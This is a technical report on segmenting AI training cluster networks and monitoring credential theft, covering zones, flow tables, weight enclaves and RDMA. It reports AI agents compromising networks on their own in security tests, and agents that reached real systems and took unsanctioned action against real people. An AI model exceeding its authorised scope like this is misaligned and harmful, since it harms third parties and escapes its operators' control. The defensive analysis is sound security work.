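# Network segmentation and credential-theft monitoring for AI training clusters

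## What a training cluster contains and what a thief would take

An AI training cluster is a group of computers, from a few dozen to tens of thousands, that work together to train a machine-learning model. Most of them have GPUs (graphics processing units) or similar accelerator chips, and fast network links let the chips work almost like one machine. A cluster at a leading AI company holds some of the company's most valuable files, above all its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It also holds many credentials, which are the passwords, keys, tokens and certificates that people and programs use to prove their identity to a computer system.

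Network segmentation divides a network into zones, each a group of machines that share the same rules about which other machines they may connect to, and allows only listed traffic between zones. Credential-theft monitoring checks for signs that someone other than the rightful holder is using a credential. Operators need both because a thief with a valid credential can pass many boundaries that would stop other intruders, and without segmentation a single stolen credential may give access to the whole cluster.

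### One job, from submission to checkpoint

A researcher starts at the login host, a shared machine that accepts connections from staff and does little computing. She logs in through the company's sign-on page or with an SSH key, which is a pair of files. The private file stays on her laptop, and the login host keeps the public one. She then uses an access token to fetch her team's code from a repository, and writes a short script that specifies the program to run, the number of GPUs and the time limit.

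The script goes to the scheduler, which assigns machines to waiting jobs. Most clusters use Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, or Kubernetes, which comes from web services and runs programs in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). The scheduler is part of the control plane, the services that schedule jobs and grant permissions. Because the scheduler can start a program on any machine it manages, an intruder who takes over the control plane rarely has to break into anything else.

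Once enough machines are free, the scheduler starts the program on each GPU node, a server that typically holds eight GPUs. The node first downloads its software, some of it from a package mirror, which is the cluster's own copy of public software collections such as PyPI, the main library collection for Python. During training, each node repeatedly reads a batch of data from storage, a separate set of file servers, computes how the weights should change, and combines its result with the other nodes' results before the next step. The job also sends measurements to an experiment tracker, a dashboard where researchers check whether the run is going well. Many teams rent the tracker from an outside company, in which case a small amount of data leaves the cluster continuously.

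Hardware fails often in a large run, so the job saves a checkpoint to storage at regular intervals. Each checkpoint is a full copy of the weights and the training state, from which the job can restart. The finished model is more or less the last checkpoint.

By this point the job has presented at least four credentials besides the researcher's own login: the repository token, a password for downloading the software, a storage key and the tracker's API key (a long string that a program sends with each request). The cluster adds others. In a common Slurm configuration, the machines authenticate one another using a secret file that is identical on all of them, and Kubernetes by default gives each container a token for communicating with the control plane.

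A thief can use some of these credentials far more easily than others. Passwords, API keys and most tokens work for whoever has a copy. A certificate works only together with a private key, so copying it is useless if that key sits in a chip that never releases it. An API key may also stay valid for years, while a workload identity usually expires within hours. A workload identity is a credential that the cluster issues automatically to one job, stating which job it is and what it may do. Some credentials also exist in many copies. If a job on 2,000 nodes receives its storage key through its settings, the key ends up in the memory of 2,000 machines, and quite often in their logs.

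### The four networks

A large cluster usually has four networks. The speeds below are typical of recent installations, though designs vary considerably. Network engineers measure speed in gigabits per second (Gb/s), and eight gigabits make one gigabyte.

| Network | What it connects | Typical speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General access | Login hosts, control plane, GPU nodes, the route to the internet | 25 to 200 Gb/s per node |
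| Accelerator fabric | GPUs in different nodes | 400 to 800 Gb/s per GPU, so 3,200 to 6,400 Gb/s for a node with eight |
| Storage | GPU nodes and file servers | 100 to 400 Gb/s per node |
| Management | Switches, power equipment and a small control computer in each server | About 1 Gb/s per machine |

The accelerator fabric is the very fast network over which the chips exchange data during training. Every GPU waits for the slowest exchange before the next step can start, so any security device that adds delay to the fabric slows the whole run. Operators use the management network to power, configure and repair machines. It is thousands of times slower than the fabric but at least as sensitive, because it connects to a control computer in each server that can restart the machine or reinstall its software even when the main system is off. An intruder on that computer works beneath the operating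 system and the security software that runs on it.

The four networks are nominally separate, but in many clusters storage traffic shares cables with general access or with the fabric, and every GPU node connects to all four networks. A compromised node can therefore bridge them unless something on the node or in the switches prevents it.

### What is worth stealing

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At the usual two bytes each, one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, and compressing them to one byte each halves that. A checkpoint from the middle of training is several times larger, about 14 terabytes for the same model, because the training method keeps extra running figures for every parameter. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need those figures. Copying 2 terabytes takes under three minutes over a 100 Gb/s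 link and about four and a half hours over a 1 Gb/s link.

Training data is bulkier. Fifteen trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) take up roughly 60 terabytes, and collections of images and video can take up petabytes. Much of this data comes from the public web, so the more tempting targets are the small sets that a company paid experts to write, which may total a few gigabytes.

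Code is smaller still, often under a gigabyte, and it contains the company's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, compares the value of such methods with that of weights. A thief can run stolen weights at once, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But the method helps with every later model too, and a thief without those resources can sell it. The report cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or nearly a threefold gain per year.

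Methods are also much harder to secure than weights. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Segmentation can protect the repository and the design documents, but it can't prevent that kind of leak. Network controls are far better suited to weights, which are large and can stay in one place.

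Computing time is also worth stealing, and a thief can use it without taking any data. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises a case from Google's threat research in which an attacker used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and high-performance machines in the victim's cloud account, then looked for more GPUs.

The last item on the list is the credential, which takes up between a few dozen and a few thousand bytes. Thieves often take it first, for several reasons. It is small enough to leave unnoticed in almost any traffic, and it can be found in settings files, logs and the memory of running programs. Thieves can use it without exploiting a software flaw, and the victim's records attribute their activity to a legitimate user or job. Most importantly, it gives access to the other items on the list. A storage key gives access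 to the weights, a repository token to the code, and a scheduler account to the GPUs.

### How a theft unfolds

Defenders commonly divide a theft into four stages. The first is entry, perhaps through a researcher's laptop, a web page exposed by mistake, or a poisoned software package that came through the mirror. The second is credential theft, in which the intruder collects the credentials on that machine. The third is lateral movement, in which the intruder uses them to reach other machines inside the network. The fourth is exfiltration, which is moving data out of the environment without permission. The middle two stages usually repeat, since each new machine yields credentials for the next, and a full intrusion can take many steps. The Last Ones, an attack simulation that the UK government's AI Security Institute built around a small company network, has 32 steps.

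Some thefts skip most of this, including one at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was deliberately reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The application on the server, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login check, and for several days anyone could get in. An intruder obtained an API key for METR's general account with a model developer and used it over three weeks to run publicly available models. This consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

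The theft involved no lateral movement and no exfiltration beyond one short string, because the key worked from anywhere. METR gives three reasons for missing the usage. First, its own evaluations generate enormous usage and so many spurious errors that staff had stopped reading much into the errors. Second, its usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that the developer was rejecting for exceeding limits. Third, METR was not paying for the usage, so it received no bill, and the developer offered no way to cap spending on that kind of key. A training cluster is at least as noisy, so the first reason probably applies more strongly there.

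METR sorts its data and credentials by sensitivity, and treats keys to public models as much less sensitive than keys to unreleased models or to models without their safeguards. The researcher had access only to the less sensitive kind, which limited the loss. METR believes the thief reached nothing else.

In May a second group, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, making heavy use of AI agents. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a query tool with a flaw that could have revealed unpublished results. The tool's database contained some sensitive material, although it wasn't supposed to. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR has since moved its public applications into an environment separate from its internal systems, a simple form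 of segmentation. This separation protects sensitive records like those in the database only if people keep them in the internal environment.

### Who the thieves are

Criminals were responsible for most of the recorded cases from 2026. The most active may be TeamPCP, a group that plants malicious code in public software collections such as PyPI. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), citing Google research, the code steals credentials, and the group then sells the data or shares it with extortion gangs. Google's analysts describe one of the group's tools as designed for Linux and able to interact with Kubernetes. Many training clusters run Kubernetes on Linux, and their package mirrors copy from the same public collections.

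In the same article's main case, a different financially motivated group used a team of AI agents to take thousands of credentials in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and launched the campaign from there, so the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate. The agents handled troubleshooting without an operator. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, reports that a larger campaign, which came to light on 1 December, lasted ten days, took an average of more than three logins a minute, and was mostly paid for by the victims. A security team that reviews its alerts each morning cannot keep up with either campaign.

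Insiders are employees, contractors and others with legitimate access, so they already have working credentials and some idea of where things are. The experts RAND consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for attackers at all five of RAND's capability levels, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Insiders can also create risk without meaning any harm, as the METR researcher did by putting a work key on a personal server.

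States have more patience and money, and they may want the weights or the methods for strategic reasons. They may also have the more mundane motive of using someone else's computers. In a case on the public record for 2026, Google suspects UNC6508, a group with links to China, of breaking into cloud accounts to run an openly available AI model on the victims' machines, where no AI company could monitor its use. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups now use Artex, an AI attack framework (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so the choice of tool is weak evidence of who is behind an intrusion.

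In all these cases, someone was using the AI agents as tools, but agents have also acted against real targets that no one told them to attack. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. In a similar incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. For a cluster operator, such an agent resembles an insider, because an agent working inside the cluster has valid credentials from the start.

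Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in late November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It also said, as Martin reports, that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But defenders now have less time to fix a mistake. The agency said a forgotten key that once went unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". For now the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC expects this may not last.

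### A test of unaided AI intruders

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is the best measurement so far of what an AI intruder can do inside a well-maintained network. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier simulations, it contained no deliberate weak route for the models to find. Security experts had reviewed its design.

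OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, the best model in April completed the much easier Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

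Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for the intruder or responding to it. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a first foothold would be. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such work.

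Because of the setup error, the test provides little evidence about entry but a good deal about the stages after it. Segmentation is meant to stop those later stages, but design review and automated controls did not stop them. Whether an alert team would have done so is untested, though 15 hours is long enough for a team to act if warned.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers will have free access to a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's skills by about the middle of 2027, well within the working life of a cluster designed today.

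## Dividing the cluster into network zones

An operator who expects intruders that skilled has to assume that one will eventually get onto a machine. The harm then depends largely on which other machines that machine can connect to and what the credentials stored on it give access to.

### Why training needs zones of its own

Most companies with a training cluster already have one zone for office machines and another for production services, the systems that answer customers' requests. Adding the cluster to either zone saves work because the rules already exist, but those rules were written for other teams' machines, and every opening one team needs in a shared zone also exposes the other team's machines. The IT department manages the office laptops, on which staff read email and browse the web, and intruders often get in that way. Product engineers run the production servers, which accept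 connections from the public and change only after review. A research or infrastructure team runs the training cluster, which has no reason to accept public connections.

Training clusters also run different software from production servers. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes users who regularly modify and recompile their own programs, and mentions one data-mining package that depends on 150 others. Nobody reviews all of that code before it runs, so an operator has to treat a training job as untrusted even when its author is trustworthy. A thief also has more to gain from a cluster. A production server holds the weights of released models, while the cluster also holds those of unreleased models, along with the code and data used to build them.

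An evaluation sandbox is an isolated environment where a company tests what a model can do, often with the model's safeguards switched off. The model under test writes much of the code that runs there. A sandbox usually holds little worth stealing, but it is a likely starting point for attacks on other machines in the cluster, so it should not share a zone with training either.

Ordinary segmentation practice needs some adapting for AI training clusters. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that the most widely used security standards fit AI training poorly. They assume that most of the traffic worth checking crosses the edge of the data centre. In a training cluster, the great majority of it runs between machines inside, and the accelerator fabric has nowhere to inspect it. Zone boundaries therefore have to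 go around groups of GPUs that train together. Segmentation is still sound advice, and RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists it among the measures to take before development begins, including in rented cloud environments.

### NIST's four zones

Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues divide a high-performance computing system into four zones by function. NIST's later companion to that guide, the *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), or SP 800-234, adjusts its general catalogue of security controls to such systems and was finalized on 4 May 2026. The table takes each zone's contents and weaknesses from the earlier guide, and the rules on who may log in from the overlay's public draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025).

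| Zone | What it contains | Who may log in (2025 draft) | A typical weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Login hosts, data-transfer hosts, web portals | All authorised users and administrators | It faces outside networks, and users can see one another's commands and jobs |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration servers, logs, name lookup | Administrators only | Its programs act on behalf of every user |
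| Computing | GPU nodes and the fast network between them | Administrators, and users on nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them | Direct memory access between nodes can bypass the operating system's protections |
| Data storage | High-speed file systems | Administrators only; users reach their files from other zones | A rogue machine that mounts the file system controls all the data on it |

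Users outside the system come in through the access zone. The draft overlay by Guo and colleagues does not allow privileges in one zone to carry over automatically to another, and it recommends that administrators reach the management zone by a path that ordinary users do not share. Users must present a second factor, such as a hardware key, when they enter the system, but connections between nodes under the same identity may then go without one. This is practical for long-running jobs, but it also means that an attacker who takes over a session can move between nodes without a second factor. The draft leaves further checks to local policy, and an operator with valuable weights should probably require the second factor again at the management zone and at checkpoint storage.

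The final overlay by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) starts from NIST's moderate baseline, which is meant for systems where a breach would do serious harm, and adjusts 60 controls. FAI recommends that AI data centres start from NIST's stricter baseline, which is meant for systems where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. FAI's advice fits a cluster with frontier weights better, but the moderate baseline is reasonable for a university or a company that fine-tunes public models.

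### From an inventory to a flow table

*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust, Part One* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends dividing a network gradually. The security vendor Elisity summarises the guide's four phases as identifying candidate resources, mapping their dependencies, determining policies, and deploying with validation. For a training cluster, these phases become five steps.

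The operator begins by listing every machine, its owner, the data on it and the credentials it stores. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also starts its implementation guidelines with a discovery phase. The usual problem is forgotten machines, because nobody writes rules for them.

The next step is to record actual traffic. Switches and servers can log which machines connected, which service they used and how much data they transferred, without storing the contents. The record has to cover both ordinary days and rare events, such as restoring a job from a checkpoint, replacing a failed node or upgrading the file system, so a month is a sensible minimum. It will also contain old mistakes and possibly an intruder's traffic, so the owner of the receiving service should approve each flow before it becomes a rule.

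The operator then groups machines by function and splits any group whose members differ in sensitivity. As a rule of thumb, two machines belong in different zones if an intruder on one would gain anything by moving to the other.

The fourth step is to write a flow table, which lists every connection allowed to cross a zone boundary. Each row needs a reason, an owner and a review date, or temporary exceptions become permanent. The last step is to set a default-deny rule, which blocks all traffic except what the operator has allowed. The safest approach is to run the rules in report-only mode for a few weeks, logging what they would have blocked, and then enforce them one zone at a time.

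Consider a company with 200 servers, which it sorts into nine zones.

| Zone | Servers | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 4 | Login hosts and one data-transfer host |
| Control | 6 | Scheduler, credential issuer, name lookup, clocks |
| Training | 120 | GPU nodes |
| Project storage | 8 | Training data, code in progress, results |
| Checkpoint storage | 12 | Checkpoints and finished weights |
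| Services | 10 | Package mirror, code repository, experiment tracker |
| Sandbox | 36 | Machines that run code written by AI agents |
| Logging | 2 | Copies of all logs |
| Management | 2 | The servers from which administrators do maintenance |

This design splits NIST's data storage zone in two because the login hosts need project files but not checkpoints. Logging is separate from Management so that an attacker with a stolen administrator account cannot erase the evidence. In the complete flow table, which has 21 rows, "From" means the side that opens the connection. Replies may return over the same connection.

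| From | To | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office laptops | Access | Log in with a second factor |
| Access | Control | Submit and check jobs |
| Access | Training | Notebook and debugging sessions on the user's assigned nodes |
| Access | Project storage | Edit files, store incoming data |
| Access | Services | Fetch code, view experiment results |
| Control | Training | Start and stop jobs |
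| Control | Sandbox | Create and erase sandboxes |
| Training | Control | Report status, request credentials, look up names |
| Training | Project storage | Read training data, write results |
| Training | Checkpoint storage | Save and load checkpoints |
| Training | Services | Download code and packages, send measurements |
| Training | Sandbox | Send an agent's commands, collect the output |
| Services | Sandbox | Copy in approved packages |
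| Both storage zones, Services, Logging | Control | Look up names, set clocks |
| Every other zone | Logging | Send log entries |
| Administrators' workstations | Management | Log in with a second factor |
| Management | Every other zone except Logging | Maintenance |
| Management | The control computer in each server | Restart, repair, reinstall |
| Security staff's workstations | Logging | Search the logs |
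| Services (package mirror only) | Listed public collections | Download packages |
| Access (data-transfer host only) | Listed data suppliers | Download training data |

Machines within a zone may connect to one another, except in Sandbox, where they may not. Sandboxes also cannot open connections to storage, and neither Checkpoint storage nor Training has a route to the internet.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

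*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) designs the network around the model weights. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The design is meant to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

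The draft's entire SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, joined by links that pass through encryption devices from two different suppliers. The network contains weight enclaves, which are zones that hold model weights and only the systems that must read them directly. In the draft, those are the systems for training, fine-tuning, inference (running a trained model) and mechanistic interpretability (research into a model's internal computations).

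Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. Each enclave must stay in a single facility, and no two may have a direct network link. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Incoming data stays in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening for hidden attacks.

The SL5 draft's zoning differs from NIST's in two main ways. Staff can use the SL5 network only from physically hardened rooms, while NIST's access zone connects to outside networks. The SL5 draft also groups machines by whether they need the model weights, while NIST puts all GPU nodes in one zone whatever they are working on, so weights pass through the same zone as everyone's experiments.

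The enclave has considerable drawbacks. Training happens inside it, so for a company's largest run it may hold most of the company's GPUs, and every change to the training code must be tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the rules on transfers may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they ask for other ideas. Only models above a capability threshold set by the company need an enclave, so smaller experiments stay in the wider network, where researchers can work faster.

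An operator who cannot air-gap a cluster can still build an enclave from part of NIST's computing and storage zones. In the worked example, Checkpoint storage is partly an enclave, but the nodes that read it also run notebooks and unreviewed code. A real enclave would need some of the 120 GPU nodes reserved for it.

### Counting reachable pairs

One simple way to measure the effect of zones is to count the ordered pairs of machines in which the first can open a connection to the second. In a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, N machines make N × (N − 1) pairs, so 5,000 machines make 24,995,000. Dividing them into ten closed zones of 500 leaves 10 × 500 × 499, or 2,495,000, about a tenth as many. Allowing all 5,000 machines to connect to 20 shared servers as well adds roughly 100,000 pairs, or 4 percent.

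The reduction is much smaller in the worked example. Its 200 servers would have 39,800 pairs in a flat network, and the flow table still allows 26,096. More than half of these are the 14,280 pairs among the GPU nodes, which have to communicate with one another. Another 4,320 come from the row that lets any GPU node send commands to any sandbox. If only ten nodes ran the agents' models and they had their own zone, that row would allow only 360 pairs.

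Operators learn more by counting the servers an intruder could reach from a given starting machine. A compromised sandbox can open connections to only two of the other 199 servers, both in Logging. A compromised login host can reach 149, and a compromised GPU node can reach 193. These figures give equal weight to permission to send a log entry and permission to log in as an administrator, so they overstate the danger from the GPU node. They still show that the GPU nodes' zone most needs narrower rules.

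The larger problem is that the count includes only single steps, while an intruder can move through several machines in turn. If the 5,000-host network has one configuration server that can log in to every machine and that every machine can connect to, the server adds about 10,000 pairs to the 2.5 million, an increase of 0.4 percent. But an intruder on any machine who takes over that server can reach any other machine in two steps, so the zones no longer contain the intrusion.

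A shared administrator account is worse because it adds nothing to the count. Guo and colleagues warn that an intruder with full control of one compute node may, depending on configuration, have full control of every system in the computing zones. OpenAI reported a similar problem after its July 2026 breach, in which one package service and one shared credential linked sandboxes that were supposed to be separate.

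A better calculation includes credentials. The analyst picks a starting machine and adds every machine it can both connect to and use, either with a credential found on the starting machine or through a service that accepts its requests. The analyst repeats this for each machine added until the set stops growing. In the worked example, a thief with a researcher's login can submit a job from Access, and the job runs in Training, which can read Checkpoint storage. The flow table permits all these steps. Whether the thief gets the company's best model depends on whether the job's storage credential opens all checkpoints or only those of the researcher's own project.

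### Systems that fit no zone neatly

A notebook is a web page where a researcher writes code, runs a few lines at a time and sees the results at once. Researchers like to run notebooks on GPU nodes, next to the real model and data. But a notebook will run any code it receives, including code from someone who has stolen the session. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, while NIST's draft overlay lets users onto whichever nodes the scheduler assigns them. A workable compromise is to give notebooks their own GPU nodes with small models and samples of data, and to require researchers to submit a job for anything that needs the full weights. In the worked example, this would remove the Access-to-Training row, and a compromised login host would then reach 29 servers instead of 149.

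Experiment trackers are hard to place in a zone because every job writes to them and every researcher reads them. Jobs should be able to send measurements to the tracker, but the tracker should never be able to open a connection to a job. Many trackers also store files that jobs upload, which can include checkpoints. Unless someone turns that feature off, copies of the weights may end up in a zone with far looser rules. A job that sends a hundred eight-byte measurements every ten seconds produces only about 7 megabytes a day, so even an enclave with a very low cap on outgoing data can report its progress.

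Interpretability research produces large amounts of data because researchers often record activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. In a model with 100 layers that each produce 16,384 two-byte numbers, one token yields about 3.3 megabytes, and a million tokens yield 3.3 terabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up only 2 terabytes, so a connection with enough capacity to export those activations could also be used to steal the model. This is a strong argument for doing the analysis inside the enclave, where the SL5 draft puts it.

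Much interpretability research is exploratory, which is hard to do in an enclave because researchers can't use notebooks there. They can develop their methods on a smaller or openly available model outside and then submit tested code to run inside. This works less well when the behaviour they want to study appears only in the largest model.

Operators should separate an AI agent's model from the code it writes. The model needs its weights, so it runs in Training or in an enclave, while its code runs in a sandbox elsewhere. The model's side opens the connection, sends commands and collects the output, and the sandbox cannot open a connection back. Thiergart and colleagues likewise put experiments conducted by AI models in confined environments outside the enclaves. Sandboxes should also have separate credentials and no shared place to leave files. Log servers could become such a place if sandboxes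 could read from them, so sandboxes should only be able to write to them.

Operators move some GPU nodes between zones to avoid leaving expensive machines idle. A node that served a sandbox in the morning may join a training job in the afternoon, and it can carry over altered files or data in memory. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues recommend resetting the GPUs, checking critical files and firmware, and rebooting the node between jobs. Reinstalling the system from a clean copy is safer when a node changes zones. Nodes in an enclave should probably not move at all.

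### Isolating the management network

Each server has a control computer, called a baseboard management controller (BMC), that has the same power over the machine whatever zone the server is in. A management network that any node can reach therefore defeats the other restrictions in the flow table. FAI recommends treating the systems that manage a cluster as Tier 0, the label security teams use for systems whose compromise gives control of everything else. In NIST's guide, the controllers connect to a dedicated network that only authorised administrators can access.

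Even on a dedicated network, controllers should be blocked from connecting to one another, since they do not need to. In a cluster of 200 servers with one controller each, an open network allows 39,800 source-destination pairs among the controllers. If only the two servers in the Management zone may connect to the controllers, 400 pairs remain, and an intruder who takes over one controller cannot move directly to another.

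A server's operating system can usually communicate with its controller over a connection inside the machine, which no switch can block. An intruder on a GPU node may therefore be able to reach the controller without touching the management network. Administrators should turn that connection off where the hardware allows it, or restrict it to tasks such as reading temperatures.

The route for administrators differs between NIST's 2024 guide and its 2025 draft overlay. The guide describes administrators logging in to the access zone and then going on to the management zone, so an intruder on a login host could wait for an administrator to connect and take over the session. In the overlay, Guo, Licata and colleagues ask for an approved gateway and for paths that do not overlap with users' paths. They also suggest putting administrators' logins and programs' requests on separate networks. The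 overlay's arrangement is better, but it needs an emergency procedure. If the gateway depends on the company's sign-on service and that service fails, nobody can get in to repair it. A sealed emergency account that works only from a console in the data centre solves this, as long as any use of it raises an alarm.

### How many zones

According to CISA (2025), dividing a network into small zones reduces the attack surface, limits lateral movement and makes small groups of machines easier to monitor. However, the benefit of adding another zone falls quickly as the number of zones grows, without a matching drop in the work required.

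| Equal zones of a 5,000-host network | Pairs of hosts inside the zones | Pairs of zones to decide on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24,995,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,495,000 | 90 |
| 100 | 245,000 | 9,900 |

Splitting the cluster into ten zones separates 22.5 million pairs of hosts. Going from ten zones to a hundred separates only 2.25 million more and adds 9,810 pairs of zones. Default deny handles most of those, but someone has to write and test each exception and remember to remove it. A wrong rule that stops a job on 2,000 eight-GPU nodes for an hour wastes 16,000 GPU-hours, or about $32,000 at $2 each. After a few such outages, staff tend to ask for broad exceptions, and a hundred zones with broad exceptions may protect the cluster less than ten well-maintained ones.

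A fixed zone for GPU nodes has to be at least as large as the largest training job, because a smaller zone would split that job across a boundary. The alternative is a temporary zone for each job, which the scheduler creates when the job starts and removes when it ends. Temporary zones give much finer separation without thousands of handwritten rules, but they need switches or network cards that can change their rules as quickly as jobs start and end. They also make the scheduler even more valuable to an intruder, because it then controls which nodes can communicate.

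For most operators, the best arrangement is a few large zones for the GPU nodes and very small ones for the checkpoints, the credential issuer, the logs and the management servers. In the worked example, the credential issuer is the first thing to move because it shares the Control zone with name lookup, which nearly every machine must be able to reach.

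## Enforcing zone boundaries at accelerator speed

A flow table separates zones only if some device drops the traffic that the table forbids. An ordinary firewall can do this on the general access network, but not on the accelerator fabric, which carries far more traffic than firewalls can inspect and where every GPU in a job waits for the slowest exchange. Operators instead put the rules into the switches and network cards that the traffic already passes through.

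### Why a firewall does not fit

The fastest fabric links in most recent clusters carry 800 Gb/s per GPU. NVIDIA's newest card, ConnectX-9, doubles that to 1.6 Tb/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reports that racks of this generation were running at four cloud providers by July.

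The worked example in the previous section had 120 GPU nodes. If each node has eight GPUs, and each GPU has 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth, their links can carry 768 Tb/s in total. If one large firewall could inspect 2 Tb/s, the operator would need 384 firewalls to inspect traffic at that rate.

Delay is as serious a problem as volume. In each training step, every GPU computes weight changes called gradients, and the GPUs add them together in an operation called all-reduce. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) explains that most communication libraries make all the GPUs synchronise before the exchange begins.

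One common method of summing gradients arranges N GPUs in a ring. Each GPU splits its gradients into N pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour in each round. After N − 1 rounds, every GPU holds the finished sum of one piece, and another N − 1 rounds distribute the sums to every GPU. With 64 GPUs, 100 megabytes of gradients and 800 Gb/s links, each round moves about 1.6 megabytes in 16 microseconds, and the 126 rounds take 2 milliseconds. A firewall that delayed each round by 20 microseconds would add 2.5 milliseconds, more than doubling the total. Real libraries overlap the rounds and hide part of such a delay, but there is little room for added delay. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of NVIDIA's own Ethernet fabric in which 99 percent of messages typically crossed the whole network within 8 to 9 microseconds at three-quarters load.

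By the same arithmetic, if a single link in the ring drops to 400 Gb/s, every round takes 31 microseconds and the whole exchange takes twice as long, even though the other 63 links are healthy. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) notes that some training methods do not wait for slow machines, but that few teams use them because of concerns about accuracy.

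Slow links are common and hard to find. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 500 GPUs that ran at a steady speed, but slower than its operators expected. The cause was faulty internal connections in two machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites research in which 59 percent of large training jobs had at least one slow component, with an average delay of about 35 percent. In *Guard* (2026), repairing degraded network paths cut the time per step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds, which on 16,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour is worth about $26,000 a day. A security rule that slows one link may not raise an error, so an operator who adds a rule to the fabric should compare step times before and after.

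### How RDMA bypasses the host's defences

In ordinary networking, a program gives its data to the operating system, which splits it into packets and passes them to the network card. Host firewalls and most security sensors work at this stage, in the operating system. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this processing would overload the main processor, so training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA). The sending machine's network card reads data directly from that machine's memory, and the receiving machine's card writes it directly into memory. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes an extension called GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the cards read and write GPU memory in the same way. RDMA runs on InfiniBand, a separate type of network with its own switches, or on Ethernet, where the RoCE v2 protocol puts the data inside ordinary internet packets.

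The operating system only helps set up the connection. A program first asks it to register a region of memory and create a queue pair, RDMA's version of a connection (Wang, Huang et al., *MTRDMA*, 2026). The operating system passes these requests to the card and records little about them. The program then sends its instructions directly to the card, so software on the host can record that a job created a queue pair but cannot inspect the data that follows. To find out how much data moved, the operator has to read counters on the card or the switch.

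During the report-only stage of a segmentation project, an operator who relies on host firewall logs will find no fabric traffic in them and may wrongly conclude that the fabric needs no rules.

RDMA has some built-in checks, including a key for each memory region and a test of packet sequence numbers. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers easily took over live connections despite these checks. The paper argues for adding the missing security functions to the network card, which would preserve the speed gained by bypassing the operating system.

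### Separation in the switches

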